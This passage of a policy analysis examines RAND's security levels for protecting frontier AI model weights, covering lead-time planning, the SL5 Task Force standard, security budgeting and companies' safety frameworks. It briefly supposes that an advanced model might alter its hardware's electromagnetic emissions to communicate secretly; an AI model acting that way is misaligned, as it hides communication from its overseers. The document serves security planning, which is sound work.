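The new names haven't settled the matter, because Dean had already defined "WSL" differently in 2025. Dean defines WSL3 as a 95 per cent chance of stopping an OC3 attempt to steal a frontier model's weights in under two months. RAND's definition includes neither the percentage nor the deadline. Dean estimates that a theft that fast needs about 2 terabytes of bandwidth a month, or roughly 0.8 megabytes per second. Doubling the size of the model would double the required speed, so the same limit on outgoing traffic might qualify a larger model for a higher level.

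Dean's levels for know-how, SSL1 to SSL5, are just as specific. They allow an attacker to get no more than 1 kilobyte of the most important 10 kilobytes of information from the past month. A forecaster needs numbers like these to model a theft, but they make a Dean level hard to compare with a RAND level with the same number and sometimes the same name. RAND hasn't used the new names consistently either. A month after introducing them, it used "SL3" in the title of a report on protecting weights.

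### What "we are at SL3" can mean

Suppose an AI company tells a government official, "We are at SL3." The company could mean any of the following, and the official would have to ask a different question in each case.

- The system meets RAND's definition, so criminal groups and insiders would probably fail to steal the weights. The official should ask how the company knows, and whether its testers have tried attacks by insiders. RAND's definition refers to "cybercrime syndicates or insider threats", and a company could read the "or" as letting it count only one of them.
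- The company has put every measure on a list in place. The official should ask which list, and who checked. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) contains 262 controls, adapted from a US government catalogue and meant to cover 31 attack vectors, so it is a more formal list than the 2024 benchmark. RAND's summary describes SL3 itself as a "standardized framework" of these controls, while the 2024 report defined it by the attackers a system would stop.
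- Most of the measures are in place. A company with 250 of the 262 controls has about 95 per cent of them, but the missing twelve might be the ones that would catch a dishonest employee. The official should ask which measures are missing and which routes to the weights they leave open.
- The company uses its own scale. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework in which "security level N" means controls "generally aligned with RAND SL N". The developer explains that it has aligned itself with RAND's goals and principles, not with the benchmarks. The official should ask what the company compared, and how close the match was.
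- The claim is about weights only. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts how a group of unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 through access that belonged to a contractor. Using a model without permission is different from copying its weights, so the incident doesn't by itself refute a claim to SL3 for weights. The official should ask how the company protects its research know-how and access to the running model.
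- The claim is about one site. A company's main data centre might meet SL3 while another copy of the weights sits with a less careful cloud provider, where a thief would be more likely to look. The official should ask where every copy is.

The official would also need to know who made the assessment and when. A company's security chief and an outside tester could assign the same level from the same evidence, but the official has more reason to trust the outside tester. Even the task force's SL5 standard would let a company's chief security officer accredit the company's own facilities.

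Many of these answers would reveal details that outsiders weren't supposed to need once they knew the level. A company might share the answers with a government in confidence, or let an independent assessor inspect the controls and publish only the result. The vocabulary makes that result easier to express, but it can't replace the inspection.

The levels have still been useful without such inspections. People who have never seen a company's controls can agree that OpenAI and Anthropic probably couldn't stop a determined state, and can argue about whether they should have to. But readers can't tell from the published estimates which of the two is more secure, or whether either has improved since 2024, because the estimates are based on different tests for different groups of companies.

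A longer claim could remove much of the ambiguity, for example "WSL3 by RAND's 2024 definition, for every copy of the weights, according to an outside assessor in August 2026". None of the published estimates is that specific.

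## The levels as a way to plan lead times

RAND warned in 2024 that some of the work SL5 requires, such as rethinking how companies build data centres, may take years. Supporters can therefore argue that the levels are useful even if nobody checks compliance, because a company that knows which level it will eventually need can look up the slow measures and start them early.

### Working back from the date of need

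If a company needs a security measure in place by date *N*, and the measure takes time *L* to complete, the latest safe start is *N* − *L*. Security planners call a measure with a large *L* a long-lead item. The company takes the list of measures from the security level and sets *N* by estimating when its models will attract the attackers that level is meant to stop.

RAND and Thiergart et al. give lead times only as "years", so the figures below are assumptions for illustration. They are three years for a shielded building for model weights, from the decision to build to the first day of use, and three months for giving all staff hardware security keys.

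| Measure | Assumed lead time | Latest start if needed in January 2030 | Latest start if needed in January 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shielded building | 3 years | January 2027 | January 2026 |
| Hardware security keys | 3 months | October 2029 | October 2028 |

In October 2026, a company that expects to need the building in January 2030 has three months left to start work on it. If the company then learns that it will need the building a year earlier, the latest start date moves to January 2026, which has already passed. The same news hardly affects its plan for the security keys, because it still has two years before it must act on them.

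If the company starts building in January 2027 anyway, the weights go without the building's protection for a year. The company can hold the model back, accept the risk, or find space in a secure facility that someone else has built. Nevo proposed that the US government fund small pilot facilities for running trained models. One use would be to house a model in an emergency, when a company discovers only after training that the model needs strong protection.

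Some decisions have to be made before the three years begin. An architect needs to know which threats the company wants to keep out, because the construction rules of Thiergart and colleagues depend on them. Security features for AI chips have to be included before "tapeout", when the designer sends the design to the factory. A customer who asks for them later has to wait for another generation of chips.

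*N* is the least certain figure because it depends on how fast AI improves and how much a foreign state wants a particular model. A company that builds a year too early pays for a building it doesn't need yet, but one that builds a year too late may have its weights stolen, which it can't undo. This is a reason to plan for a date earlier than the company's best guess, at least for models whose theft could cause serious harm.

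### When to start the next level

RAND generally recommends that a company complete mature versions of one level's controls before investing in the next. Cost and effort rise steeply from level to level, and a strong defence on one route to the weights doesn't make up for a gap on another.

The advice changes for a company that has to climb several levels within a few years. RAND says it may need to identify the higher-level measures that it can't complete quickly and begin them while still working on the lower levels. Suppose, again for illustration, that a company needs a year to finish SL3, another year for the quicker parts of SL4 and SL5, and three years for the building. Doing these in order takes five years, but starting the building at once, alongside the other work, cuts the total to three.

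Early work on slow measures could also reconcile two claims that seem to conflict. Dean's forecast for AI 2027 has a top-priority government effort taking a leading company from SL3 to SL5 in about twelve months. Thiergart and colleagues maintain that companies can't add SL5's facilities and hardware at short notice. Both could be right if the company had already done the slow work, or if the government had a suitable site to hand over. Otherwise twelve months looks too short, unless emergency powers and money can speed up construction much more than usual.

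Planning for SL5 was harder still in 2024, when RAND judged it "currently not possible" to achieve. RAND had left out measures that required novel research, but several it included still needed development. For example, it recommended specialised hardware that would let a company run a model for customers while giving outsiders only a very narrow interface to the weights. The lead time for SL5 therefore included time to design equipment that nobody could yet buy, which is harder to estimate than construction time.

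A year later, Thiergart (2025), the head of the SL5 Task Force, still listed it as an open problem in the conference talk *Security* whether companies could keep running their models at all under SL5. RAND's 2026 design for secure inference data centres proposes one answer, but a company that adopts it still has to build the facility.

### A standard for the slow parts of SL5

The SL5 Task Force bases its whole programme on lead times. It aims for leading AI companies to be able to protect their infrastructure against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029, and to activate SL5 within six months of choosing to do so (*About*, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, gives the activation time as three to six months.

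About 100 people work on the technical side, and a separate group of industry security leaders gives direction. In the acknowledgements, Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency. They add that being listed doesn't imply endorsement of everything in the document, so the list is evidence that the companies took part but not that they have agreed to meet the requirements.

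The task force released version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026, posted it as a preprint in May and updated the web edition in June. The June edition, by Thiergart and colleagues, contains 43 controls in 10 families. It is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls that high-security organisations commonly use. NIST leaves blanks in many controls for each organisation to fill in. The overlay keeps NIST's text, fills some of the blanks with values suited to SL5, and adds guidance.

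One NIST control, for example, requires an organisation to use diverse technologies for components it selects. Thiergart and colleagues apply this to the devices that encrypt traffic between a company's secure sites, and require at least two in a row from different suppliers. An attacker who finds a flaw in one product still faces the other. Companies that already use the NIST catalogue can see what SL5 adds, which is one reason the task force chose this format.

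The largest families are system and communications protection, with eleven controls, and supply chain risk management, with nine. Ten of the 43 controls consist mostly of applying NIST's existing supply chain guidance. The construction rules are not among the 43 because the NIST catalogue has no direct equivalent. The task force adapted them from ICD 705, the US intelligence community's directive on secure rooms for its most sensitive information.

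The first version covers only what companies must plan years ahead:

| Area | Examples of what the standard requires | Why a company can't leave it until later |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | Secure zones with unbroken walls, floor and ceiling, shielding against radio emissions, and no windows unless safety codes require them | Builders have to design the shielding into the structure |
| Hardware | AI chips that stop the host computer from reading their memory, run only authorised code and resist physical tampering | Chip makers need years to develop these features |
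| Workforce | Five grades of vetting, with two people of the top grade present whenever anyone is in a secure zone | The company has to build a vetting system, and may need government help or new legal powers |

Network design also involves a decision with a long lead time. Thiergart and colleagues want each set of machines with direct access to the weights to sit in a single building, with hardware that caps how fast data can leave. The cap should be low enough that copying the weights out would take impractically long, even if nobody noticed the attempt. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media. This rule might prevent a company from training one model across several distant sites, so the company needs to know about it before choosing where to build.

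Some of the required hardware isn't yet on the market. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor to isolate their memory, while SL5 requires the AI chip to control this itself. They say it's an open question whether suitable chips will be available in time. A company can close another gap without the chip makers' help by letting its chips run only combined blocks of code that it has checked for leaks, so that an attacker can't string approved operations together to smuggle data out. This complicates the company's engineering, and it still needs chips that isolate their own memory.

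Backward planning doesn't work for another requirement, screening all incoming data for content designed to corrupt or manipulate a model. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that no existing method works reliably against sophisticated attackers. Companies will need research breakthroughs, they write, and nobody can predict how long those will take. Under the standard, companies should instead hold outside data in a separate staging area, use the best screening available and fund research into better methods.

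Completing all 43 controls would not bring a company to SL5. Thiergart and colleagues say that many other controls are necessary, including most of those in existing high-security baselines, and they plan to map the US Defense Department's requirements for secret-level cloud systems to SL5 in later versions. Companies can use the first version to see what work to begin, which is how supporters say they should use the levels, but they can't use it to claim they have reached one.

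### Keeping the option open

The task force wants companies to have the slow parts of SL5 ready, so that each can switch to SL5 when it decides the danger justifies it. It calls this goal "optionality" and doesn't ask companies to operate at SL5 now. Nevo makes the same case for a national programme and argues that building the tools does not in itself slow AI development.

Operating under SL5 is a greater burden than preparing for it. Under the standard's rules, the network would have no outside connections, and researchers could not write and run code interactively on the machines that hold the weights. Nobody could bring a wireless device into a secure zone. These rules would slow research considerably, and a company that adopted them years before its rivals could fall behind.

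Thiergart said in her 2025 talk that US security clearances take too long for the AI industry, and that the strict separation of staff typical of government programmes would reduce companies' productivity too much. An option lets a company put off most of these burdens while doing the construction and hardware work that it can't speed up later.

If activation takes time *A*, the company has to decide by *N* − *A* and start each long-lead item by *N* − *A* − *L*. With a three-year building, six months to activate and a need in January 2030, construction has to start by July 2026, not January 2027. Those six months cover only the last step, so a company that starts from nothing can't reach SL5 in that time.

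An option on a building lasts for decades, but options that depend on staff and chips expire sooner. Thiergart and colleagues call for rescreening staff every 18 months at the lowest grade and every 13 months at the highest. Vetted employees leave, and companies replace their AI chips with newer models that may have different security features. A company that prepared thoroughly in 2028 and then let its preparations lapse might no longer be able to activate within six months in 2030.

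Someone also has to decide to use the option. The standard protects models that pass capability thresholds, but Thiergart and colleagues leave each company to set them. A company in close competition has good reason to set the thresholds high or delay the decision, because the restrictions would affect its own research first. Nevo recognises this pressure and says that governments could later require, reward or simply allow adoption of the tools. If adoption stays voluntary, the option solves the problem of construction but doesn't change companies' incentives to use it.

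The task force's 2028/2029 target is hard to reconcile with its own account of when companies will need SL5. Its main case is a company whose AI systems are close to doing all of its AI research. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, and a January 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive wrote that AI might be one to two years from building its own successors. By the second estimate, such a company would need SL5 between early 2027 and early 2028, before the target period or just as it begins.

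Earlier statements show the same gap. In May 2025 Thiergart thought the work had to happen within one to two years, while the task force's mission allowed three. She thought the effort was probably about three years late. In an essay published by IFP, a US think tank, Nevo called for government coordination over the next two to three years. The Institute for Security and Technology says that on the default path companies will probably not reach SL5 before AI research becomes automated.

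The task force has since moved from writing requirements to testing them. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a recruitment page for a research training programme, announces a prototype SL5 data centre to be developed with frontier AI companies. The planned work includes physically testing its components and measuring how much an isolated network slows researchers down. The method badly needs measured figures for *L*, and prototypes could provide them to replace guesses.

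### Attackers who improve during construction

A building that takes three years to finish reflects what its designers knew about attackers at the start. RAND based its levels on scores that estimated how feasible attacks were in 2024, and warned that some scores might change substantially. It also thought the scores could be too low even for 2024, because most of the advanced operations its experts knew about had never become public.

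Under RAND's "above 1" rule, the scores affect which level each defence belongs to. The defence against attacks through the services and equipment an organisation uses first appears at SL2 because amateurs scored only 1 on these attacks. If AI tools raised that score to 2, the defence would move to SL1, and a company that had met the old SL1 benchmark would fall short of the new one even though its security had not changed.

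AI could also change which class an attacker belongs to. RAND grades an operation by its capability, not its staff size, so ten criminals could count as OC4 if AI agents let them do the work of 100 professionals. SL3 would then stop fewer of a company's likely attackers, so a company at that level would have to plan for SL4 sooner, even if no foreign state had become more interested in its models.

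Early evidence of this kind of change appeared in 2025. Thiergart reported that someone had used o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, to find a previously unknown vulnerability in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Finding a vulnerability is only one step in an attack, and the case doesn't show that an amateur could have carried out the rest. But RAND cited market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for each such vulnerability, so a cheap way to find them would help poorer attackers most.

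Defenders can use AI to find and fix vulnerabilities too. Nevo expects attackers to benefit first, because they can use a new tool as soon as it works, while defenders often have to evaluate it, get approval and coordinate its rollout. AI may eventually shorten the time a company needs to secure its software. It will probably speed up construction less, so the slowest measures could take up a growing share of the planned time.

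Physical measures should age better than software controls, since finding software vulnerabilities doesn't help an attacker get through a locked door, but their requirements can still change. Thiergart and colleagues require shielded enclosures for the racks that hold the most sensitive models, partly because an advanced model might alter its hardware's electromagnetic emissions to communicate secretly. Designers concerned only with human eavesdroppers might have thought it enough to shield the outer walls.

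### Testing the schedule against GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's ratings of its own models' hacking ability provide a rough test of the task force's schedule. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" on 5 February 2026, as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. On 7 August, Reuters reported that the company could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra would reach "Critical", a higher level. OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), about seven months after the first High rating and 25 days after the public warning.

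Suppose that SL5 had been available and took six months to put in place, and that OpenAI had needed it by the date of the Critical rating. If OpenAI had decided to adopt SL5 on the day of the August warning, it would have had SL5 in place in February 2027, five months late. To be ready on 1 September, it would have had to decide by 1 March, less than four weeks after its first High rating.

In reality the option did not exist, and the task force's target was still at least 16 months away. If building takes about three years and activation about six months, construction would have had to begin by March 2023, more than a year before RAND published its levels. Late-2026 press estimates put OpenAI at or just below level 3. Reuters also reported that OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, which suggests that some of those controls were introduced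 after the work had started.

None of this proves that Astra needed SL5, because OpenAI's scale measures what a model can do, and RAND left others to decide how much protection that calls for. The case for strong protection is still clear enough, because a state that stole the weights could use the model's hacking ability without OpenAI's restrictions.

Apart from what OpenAI's safety framework obliges the company to do at the Critical level, planners need it to name security measures early. Nevo criticised the framework's second version for committing to no concrete security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. His example isn't about hacking, so it is only indirect evidence about the Critical cyber level. Still, a security team can't work out when to start preparing from a general promise of adequate security. A commitment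 to SL4 or SL5 would at least tell the team which buildings, chips and staff to start on.

The Astra dates are stronger evidence against the task force's timetable than against backward planning, which would have shown the shortfall in advance. They also suggest that a company shouldn't wait for a model's test results before deciding, because the six months of activation may be longer than the warning those results give. It would have to act on a forecast that may be wrong.

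## The levels as a guide to spending

A company that knows which level it will need, and by when, still has to decide what to pay for. RAND said in 2024 that its framework helps organisations identify "priorities and next steps". The benchmarks are useful for finding missing defences but much less useful for ranking them, and they don't show whether filling a gap is worth the money.

### Comparing a company with a benchmark

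Security teams call this kind of comparison a gap analysis. With RAND's levels, it takes four steps.

1. Choose the asset and the attacker. For research know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest also considering its "shelf life", the time before rivals discover it or something better replaces it. A technique that rivals will find within weeks rarely justifies a shielded room.
2. Read the benchmark for the matching level, along with those for all the levels below it.
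3. Compare the list with what is in place, in every setting where the weights exist. A control that protects the training cluster may be missing from a customer's servers.
4. Judge the differences. As RAND advises, treat a consistent shortfall as a warning, but allow for other means to the same end.

The last step needs the most judgement. Suppose a company aiming for SL3 has no insider threat programme, lets researchers copy the weights directly, doesn't review their access, and never asks its testers to play a dishonest employee. These four gaps all help the same attacker, a malicious insider, so the company almost certainly falls short of SL3.

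Another company might also lack four SL3 measures, but ones scattered across different areas, such as decoy systems to lure intruders and a check on every device that joins the office network. The device check matters much less if the office network gives no access to anything sensitive. The security team can test each reason for skipping a measure by naming the attack the measure would stop and the existing control that stops it instead.

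Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used a different gap analysis to set the insight levels. Experts judged, yes or no, whether each attack was feasible and whether defences could reduce it. The team converted the totals to a five-point scale and compared attackers' capabilities with the strength of the defences to calculate "gap scores", which showed where a draft level was too weak or too strong. But yes-or-no answers mainly measure how many experts think a defence helps, not how much it reduces the chance of theft, so a company can't use them to work out what a defence is worth.

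### Three routes to the weights

RAND warns that a company can't make up for a gap on one attack route by overspending on another. Its example is a company that has comprehensive security but has forgotten a less secure copy of the weights. A thief who finds that copy doesn't have to get past the company's other defenses.

If an attacker tries three independent routes to the weights, with chances of success *a*, *b* and *c*, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*). With a 30 per cent chance on each route, that is about 66 per cent.

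| Where the company spends | Software route | Physical route | Insider route | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 30% | 30% | 30% | 66% |
| Software only | 5% | 30% | 30% | 53% |
| All three | 15% | 15% | 15% | 39% |

Even a perfect defence of the software route would leave the total at 51 per cent. Fixing that route also makes improvements to the others more effective. Initially, each percentage point off the insider route lowers the total by 0.49 points, but once the software route is down to 5 per cent, the same improvement lowers it by 0.67.

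The comparison isn't quite fair, because the company that spreads its money takes 45 points off the three routes combined, while the one that concentrates on software takes off only 25. It would be fairer to assume that each halving of a route's chance costs the same. Three halvings spent on software would then bring that route below 4 per cent but leave the total at 53 per cent, while one halving on each route would bring the total to 39 per cent. The advice to spread spending therefore depends on a route becoming harder to improve as it gets safer, which seems likely but isn't certain for every defence.

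It also depends on the three attacks being alternatives. If the attacker instead has to steal a password, then break into an internal server, then get past a limit on outgoing data, the chance of completing all three steps is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent. Three halvings reduce this to about 0.34 per cent however the company divides them among the steps, so it should buy the cheapest ones.

Some of RAND's attack vectors are independent paths to the weights, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that real attackers typically chain several vectors, in sequence or in parallel. A company therefore needs a map of how an attacker could combine them, which the benchmark doesn't provide. The map may show that one control blocks many routes. For example, limiting outgoing data blocks most thefts over a network, but doesn't stop someone from carrying off a disk.

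### Which measures do most of the work

RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and barely disrupted legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. A company that finds this measure on RAND's list may still not know whether to buy it before or after the others.

In general, the experts agreed more on which measures belong in each level than on which contribute most to security, especially at the higher levels, where measures cost most. The 2026 framework for research know-how leaves each company to rank the measures itself.

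That is a reasonable answer for a company whose experienced security team can rank the measures itself, but it is less helpful to a finance director with money for five of the twenty measures the team wants.

RAND does give some hints about priorities:

- At SL1, buy existing security products, because a company that builds its own is more likely to introduce new weaknesses than fix old ones.
- At SL2, look for blind spots and deal with the most common attacks first, through email security, password rules and multifactor authentication.
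- At SL3, cut the number of people who can reach the weights, and make the software they use to do so harder to copy from.
- At SL4, adopt confidential computing, which keeps data protected inside the processor while a program uses it.

The experts overwhelmingly agreed on the value of confidential computing and the importance of modern, well-implemented security foundations. The second point also has industry support. Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, told a US House subcommittee in June 2026 that frontier AI doesn't require novel security practices and that companies should build on established ones.

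### A budget without levels

Economists ask instead how much another dollar of security would save. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb set out the best-known model in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). Under their model, a company should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar.

Let *v* be the chance that an attack succeeds without extra spending, and *S*(*z*) the chance after the company spends *z*. Let *L* be the loss from a successful attack, multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks. The company chooses the *z* that makes this as large as possible:

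(*v* − *S*(*z*)) × *L* − *z*

This calculation uses the 66 per cent from the three-route example as *v* and $1 billion as *L*. It assumes that the first $10 million halves the chance of theft and that each further halving costs more than the last, following *S*(*z*) = *v* / (1 + *z*/10), with *z* in millions of dollars. The best budget is about $71 million, which cuts the chance of theft to about 8 per cent. If the first halving takes $100 million instead, the best budget rises to about $157 million, and the chance falls only to 26 per cent. A company that doesn't know how much its spending reduces the chance of theft can't tell which budget is right.

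For the two families of functions that Gordon and Loeb studied, the best budget never exceeds about 37 per cent of the expected loss, *v* × *L*. The finance director can use this as a ceiling only if the company can estimate the loss.

To budget by security level, a company needs a target attacker, a benchmark and an honest inventory of its controls, which together give it a list of controls to buy. A marginal budget tells the company how much to spend, but it requires estimates of the chance of an attack, the chance that the attack succeeds, the size of the loss and the effect of each extra dollar.

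RAND's feasibility scores are for a target with about SL1 protection, so they might help with *v*. They supply little of the second set because they don't measure how far the chance falls once a company has SL3 or SL4.

RAND explains that a company can't protect a model from states by spending just enough that stealing it would cost more than it is worth. Someone might estimate that an attack through the Chrome browser costs $500,000, the price of buying or developing an exploit. But a state that already has an exploit can reuse it for much less.

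The marginal approach has a further problem at the upper levels because it depends on buying security in small amounts. Comer and Young (2026) concluded in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre "has limited upside". They favour a custom facility with fixed software, no networking and few people on site. A company that built only part of such a facility would not get a proportionate share of the protection.

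Timing also affects the cost of security. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argues in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that building security in from the start is simpler and more cost-effective than adding it later, and is sometimes the only option. The Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, estimated in *The Compute Coalition* (2026) that opening a 100-megawatt US data centre a year late would cost more than $500 million over its lifetime, or over 5 per cent of its value. That estimate is for delays from permits and grid connections, but a year's delay to rebuild walls and replace equipment would presumably cost about as much, plus the cost of the work itself.

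A company can combine the two approaches by using the benchmark to check for overlooked attack routes, then ordering the missing measures by a rough guess at how much risk each removes per dollar. The guesses may be poor, but without them the company would have to treat every missing measure as equally urgent.

### What the levels cost

Few estimates of what the levels cost have been published, and RAND's 2024 chapter on them contains no dollar amounts. A security budget would also leave out part of the burden, since RAND expects SL4 to require significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience and efficiency than the levels below it.

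SL3 should be the easiest of the upper levels to price. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare the measures at the corresponding insight level with those that security-conscious defence contractors already maintain. RAND's SL3 benchmark for weights also includes NIST SP 800-171, a set of requirements that many US defence contractors must meet. Those contractors' spending could give an AI company a starting figure, though none of them guards a file as attractive to thieves as a frontier model's weights.

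Nevo estimates in his essay for IFP that building full-scale SL5 facilities would take "tens of billions in funding". He gives no calculation, and doesn't say how many facilities the money would buy or how large they would be. He also doesn't separate the cost of security from that of the chips, power and buildings that any large AI data centre needs. The figure therefore indicates the programme's scale but doesn't give the price of moving from SL4 to SL5.

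RAND's summary of its 2026 design for secure inference data centres says developers can build them today with proven technologies, but it gives no price either.

### The case for public money

Nevo argues for a national SL5 programme partly because some of the harm from weak security falls outside the company. If a foreign state hid a backdoor in an AI system for use in a future war, the developer's profits wouldn't suffer in peacetime. Companies also compete closely, so one that spends heavily on security falls behind unless its rivals do the same.

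The Gordon–Loeb example shows how much the first argument could matter. With a loss of $1 billion, the best budget was $71 million. If the theft would cost everyone else another $9 billion, the best budget for society rises to about $247 million. A company that counts only its own loss would spend about $176 million less than that.

This shows that someone should spend more, but not that taxpayers should. A government could instead make companies liable for the harm or require a minimum level of security. Applying that requirement to every developer would also deal with the competition problem. In its study of compliance regimes, RAND warned that overly strict requirements could limit innovation, create barriers for small firms and harm US competitiveness. Subsidies avoid some of those problems, but may pay for work that companies would have done anyway.

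Public money has a stronger claim where governments control something that companies can't buy. SL5 probably depends on such help, while SL1 and SL2 are mostly ordinary good practice, so the levels suggest a rough division, with companies paying for the lower levels and governments helping with the top. Nevo's programme covers five areas:

| Area | What the government would fund or do | Who would be responsible |
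|---|---|---|
| Software | Audit AI companies' code, rewrite insecure programs and prove mathematically that critical software works as specified | National Security Agency (NSA), with the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA; DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency |
| Hardware | Develop tamper-resistant equipment, build test facilities and map the supply chain | National Science Foundation, DARPA, Commerce Department, CISA or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
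| Staff | Design screening for people with access to sensitive systems | CISA and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency |
| Facilities | Study feasibility, build small pilots, then build at full scale | Defense Department, Energy Department and CAISI |
| Shared support | Stage quarterly attacks on important AI systems and share intelligence about threats | NSA, US Cyber Command, CIA and other intelligence agencies |

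The National Security Council and the White House science office would coordinate the work, though Nevo thinks each part is worth doing on its own. The government would own the full-scale facilities and run them through partnerships with companies, much as the Energy Department does with its national laboratories.

The programme is more cautious than its price suggests, because it would spend the tens of billions only in the last stage of the facilities work, after a feasibility study and pilots. The government could stop if those went badly. But the pilots would only run finished models, so the government would learn little from them about the cost of securing a large training run.

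Nevo led the team that defined SL5 and directs the RAND centre that published the data centre design and urged building prototypes. His involvement makes him well placed to say what is missing, but it is also a reason for someone else to check the costs before the government commits to full-scale construction.

Brianna Rosen, who judged OpenAI and Anthropic to be short of SL3, and Christopher Covino propose a smaller first step in *After Mythos* (2026), an IAPS memo. They want the White House, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and CAISI to launch a small secure inference pilot with industry to test the feasibility and cost of advanced security measures. They set no budget for the pilot and don't tie it to a RAND level. They ask Congress for at least $84 million a year for CAISI, but that would cover all of the centre's duties.

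Industry's joint spending is smaller still. Meserole said the Frontier Model Forum, whose six members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations since its founding nearly three years earlier. The members' own security budgets are separate and probably far larger, but a joint fund of that size couldn't pay for facilities on the scale Nevo describes.

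A pilot would be most useful if it produced the numbers that both kinds of budget lack. Its builders could record the extra cost per megawatt over an ordinary data centre and the computing capacity lost to the security rules. Nevo's quarterly attacks, which would include physical break-ins and the use of insiders' credentials, could show how often skilled attackers still get through. Repeating the attacks as the builders added each defence would give a first estimate of how much that defence reduces the risk.

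## How the levels enter company commitments, codes and law

RAND can't make anyone pay for the security measures it lists. Its levels gain force when a company or government ties a consequence to one of them, for example by promising not to release a model until its weights have a certain degree of protection. Some AI companies now refer to RAND's levels in their safety frameworks, the policies that explain how they will handle dangerous capabilities. Companies also use such frameworks to answer to regulators.

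### Four ways to use a level

A text can use a level in any of four ways, which differ in what happens to a company that falls short.

- Word: the level describes how secure a company is. If the description is wrong, someone may correct it, but nothing else follows.
- Target: the company, or someone advising it, names a level it should reach. Missing the target may be embarrassing, but the company can carry on.
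- Threshold for action: a decision, such as whether to train or release a model, depends on reaching the level.
- Certificate: customers or regulators rely on an authorised assessor's finding that the company meets the level.

RAND and its supporters reject only the use of the levels as a certification, but a threshold can restrict a company more than a certificate does. A company might have to stop training a valuable model because its own staff judged that its security was below SL3, even though no assessor visited. A certificate that no customer or regulator asks for has hardly any effect. How much a threshold restricts a company depends on what exceptions it allows and who decides whether the company has reached it.

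### Google DeepMind's thresholds

Google DeepMind, in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), matches security levels to what a model can do. It defines "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could contribute to severe harm if nobody added safeguards, and recommends a minimum security level for each. These are the recommendations in version 3.1, from April 2026:

| What the model can do | Security level | Google's reasoning |
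|---|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | A leak could be very damaging, but the people who would gain most are unlikely to attempt thefts at the level of RAND's OC3 |
| Help with major cyberattacks enough to add severe harm | 2+ | States might want the model, but automated defence could limit the damage, so higher security probably isn't worth the cost to innovation |
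| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | 2+ | The harm would develop more slowly, and society could defend itself |
| Speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | 3 | A thief could use the model to build more powerful ones, though the weights alone would give only part of the benefit |
| Do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could quickly reach much greater capabilities |

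Google's level "2+", which is not on RAND's scale, adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups to RAND's SL2. These include a dedicated insider risk team, background checks and round-the-clock incident response. Earlier versions of Google's framework recommended plain SL2, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI.

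The change strengthens the recommendation but makes it harder to compare with RAND's scale. Insiders and well-resourced criminals are roughly the attackers that SL3 is meant to stop. Google claims only that the extra measures in 2+ address the risk, not that they would stop these attackers. An outsider can't tell how close those measures come to SL3.

The levels are more helpful for understanding Google's reasoning about cyberattacks. Google accepts that states may want such a model but recommends a level that wouldn't be expected to stop them. Critics can see which attackers Google has chosen not to plan for and argue about that choice, although Google adds that its actual security may commonly exceed the recommended minimum.

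Google presents the levels as recommendations for the whole industry, then gives them some force through its rule for accepting risk. When a model reaches a critical capability level, Google treats its security as acceptable if any of these is true:

- The protection of the weights has reached the recommended level.
- Google "otherwise" judges the protection adequate, for example because it matches or exceeds the security of other models with similar capabilities.
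- Google judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

Reaching the recommended level is therefore enough to satisfy the rule, but not required. The rule covers further development as well as release, so in principle it could stop a training run, but only if Google was below the recommended level and also judged its own security inadequate. In practice, the level is a default, and someone at Google has to justify departing from it. That could still have some value inside the company, especially if the people making the case are not the people who want to release the model.

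The comparison with other models is the weakest part of the rule. If every developer made this comparison, each could justify its security by pointing to the others, and none would have to improve. Google recognises that security measures do little for society unless all the relevant developers adopt them, and says the whole industry must take on SL4 for models that can automate AI research. But its rule lets Google treat a widespread weakness as a reason to accept less security.

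Google also decides whether it has met the rule. It has some evidence to work from, because its infrastructure undergoes penetration testing, in which testers try to break in. But the GovAI review criticises Google for relying on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders, and for not explaining who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. Google aims to inform governments when a model poses an "unmitigated and material" risk to public safety, but that wouldn't obviously cover a model whose security Google had judged adequate at a lower level than it recommends.

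### Anthropic's recommendation to the industry

Anthropic names a higher security level than Google does for some weapons risks, but commits to less. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that this included pausing if the company couldn't put the required measures in place in time.

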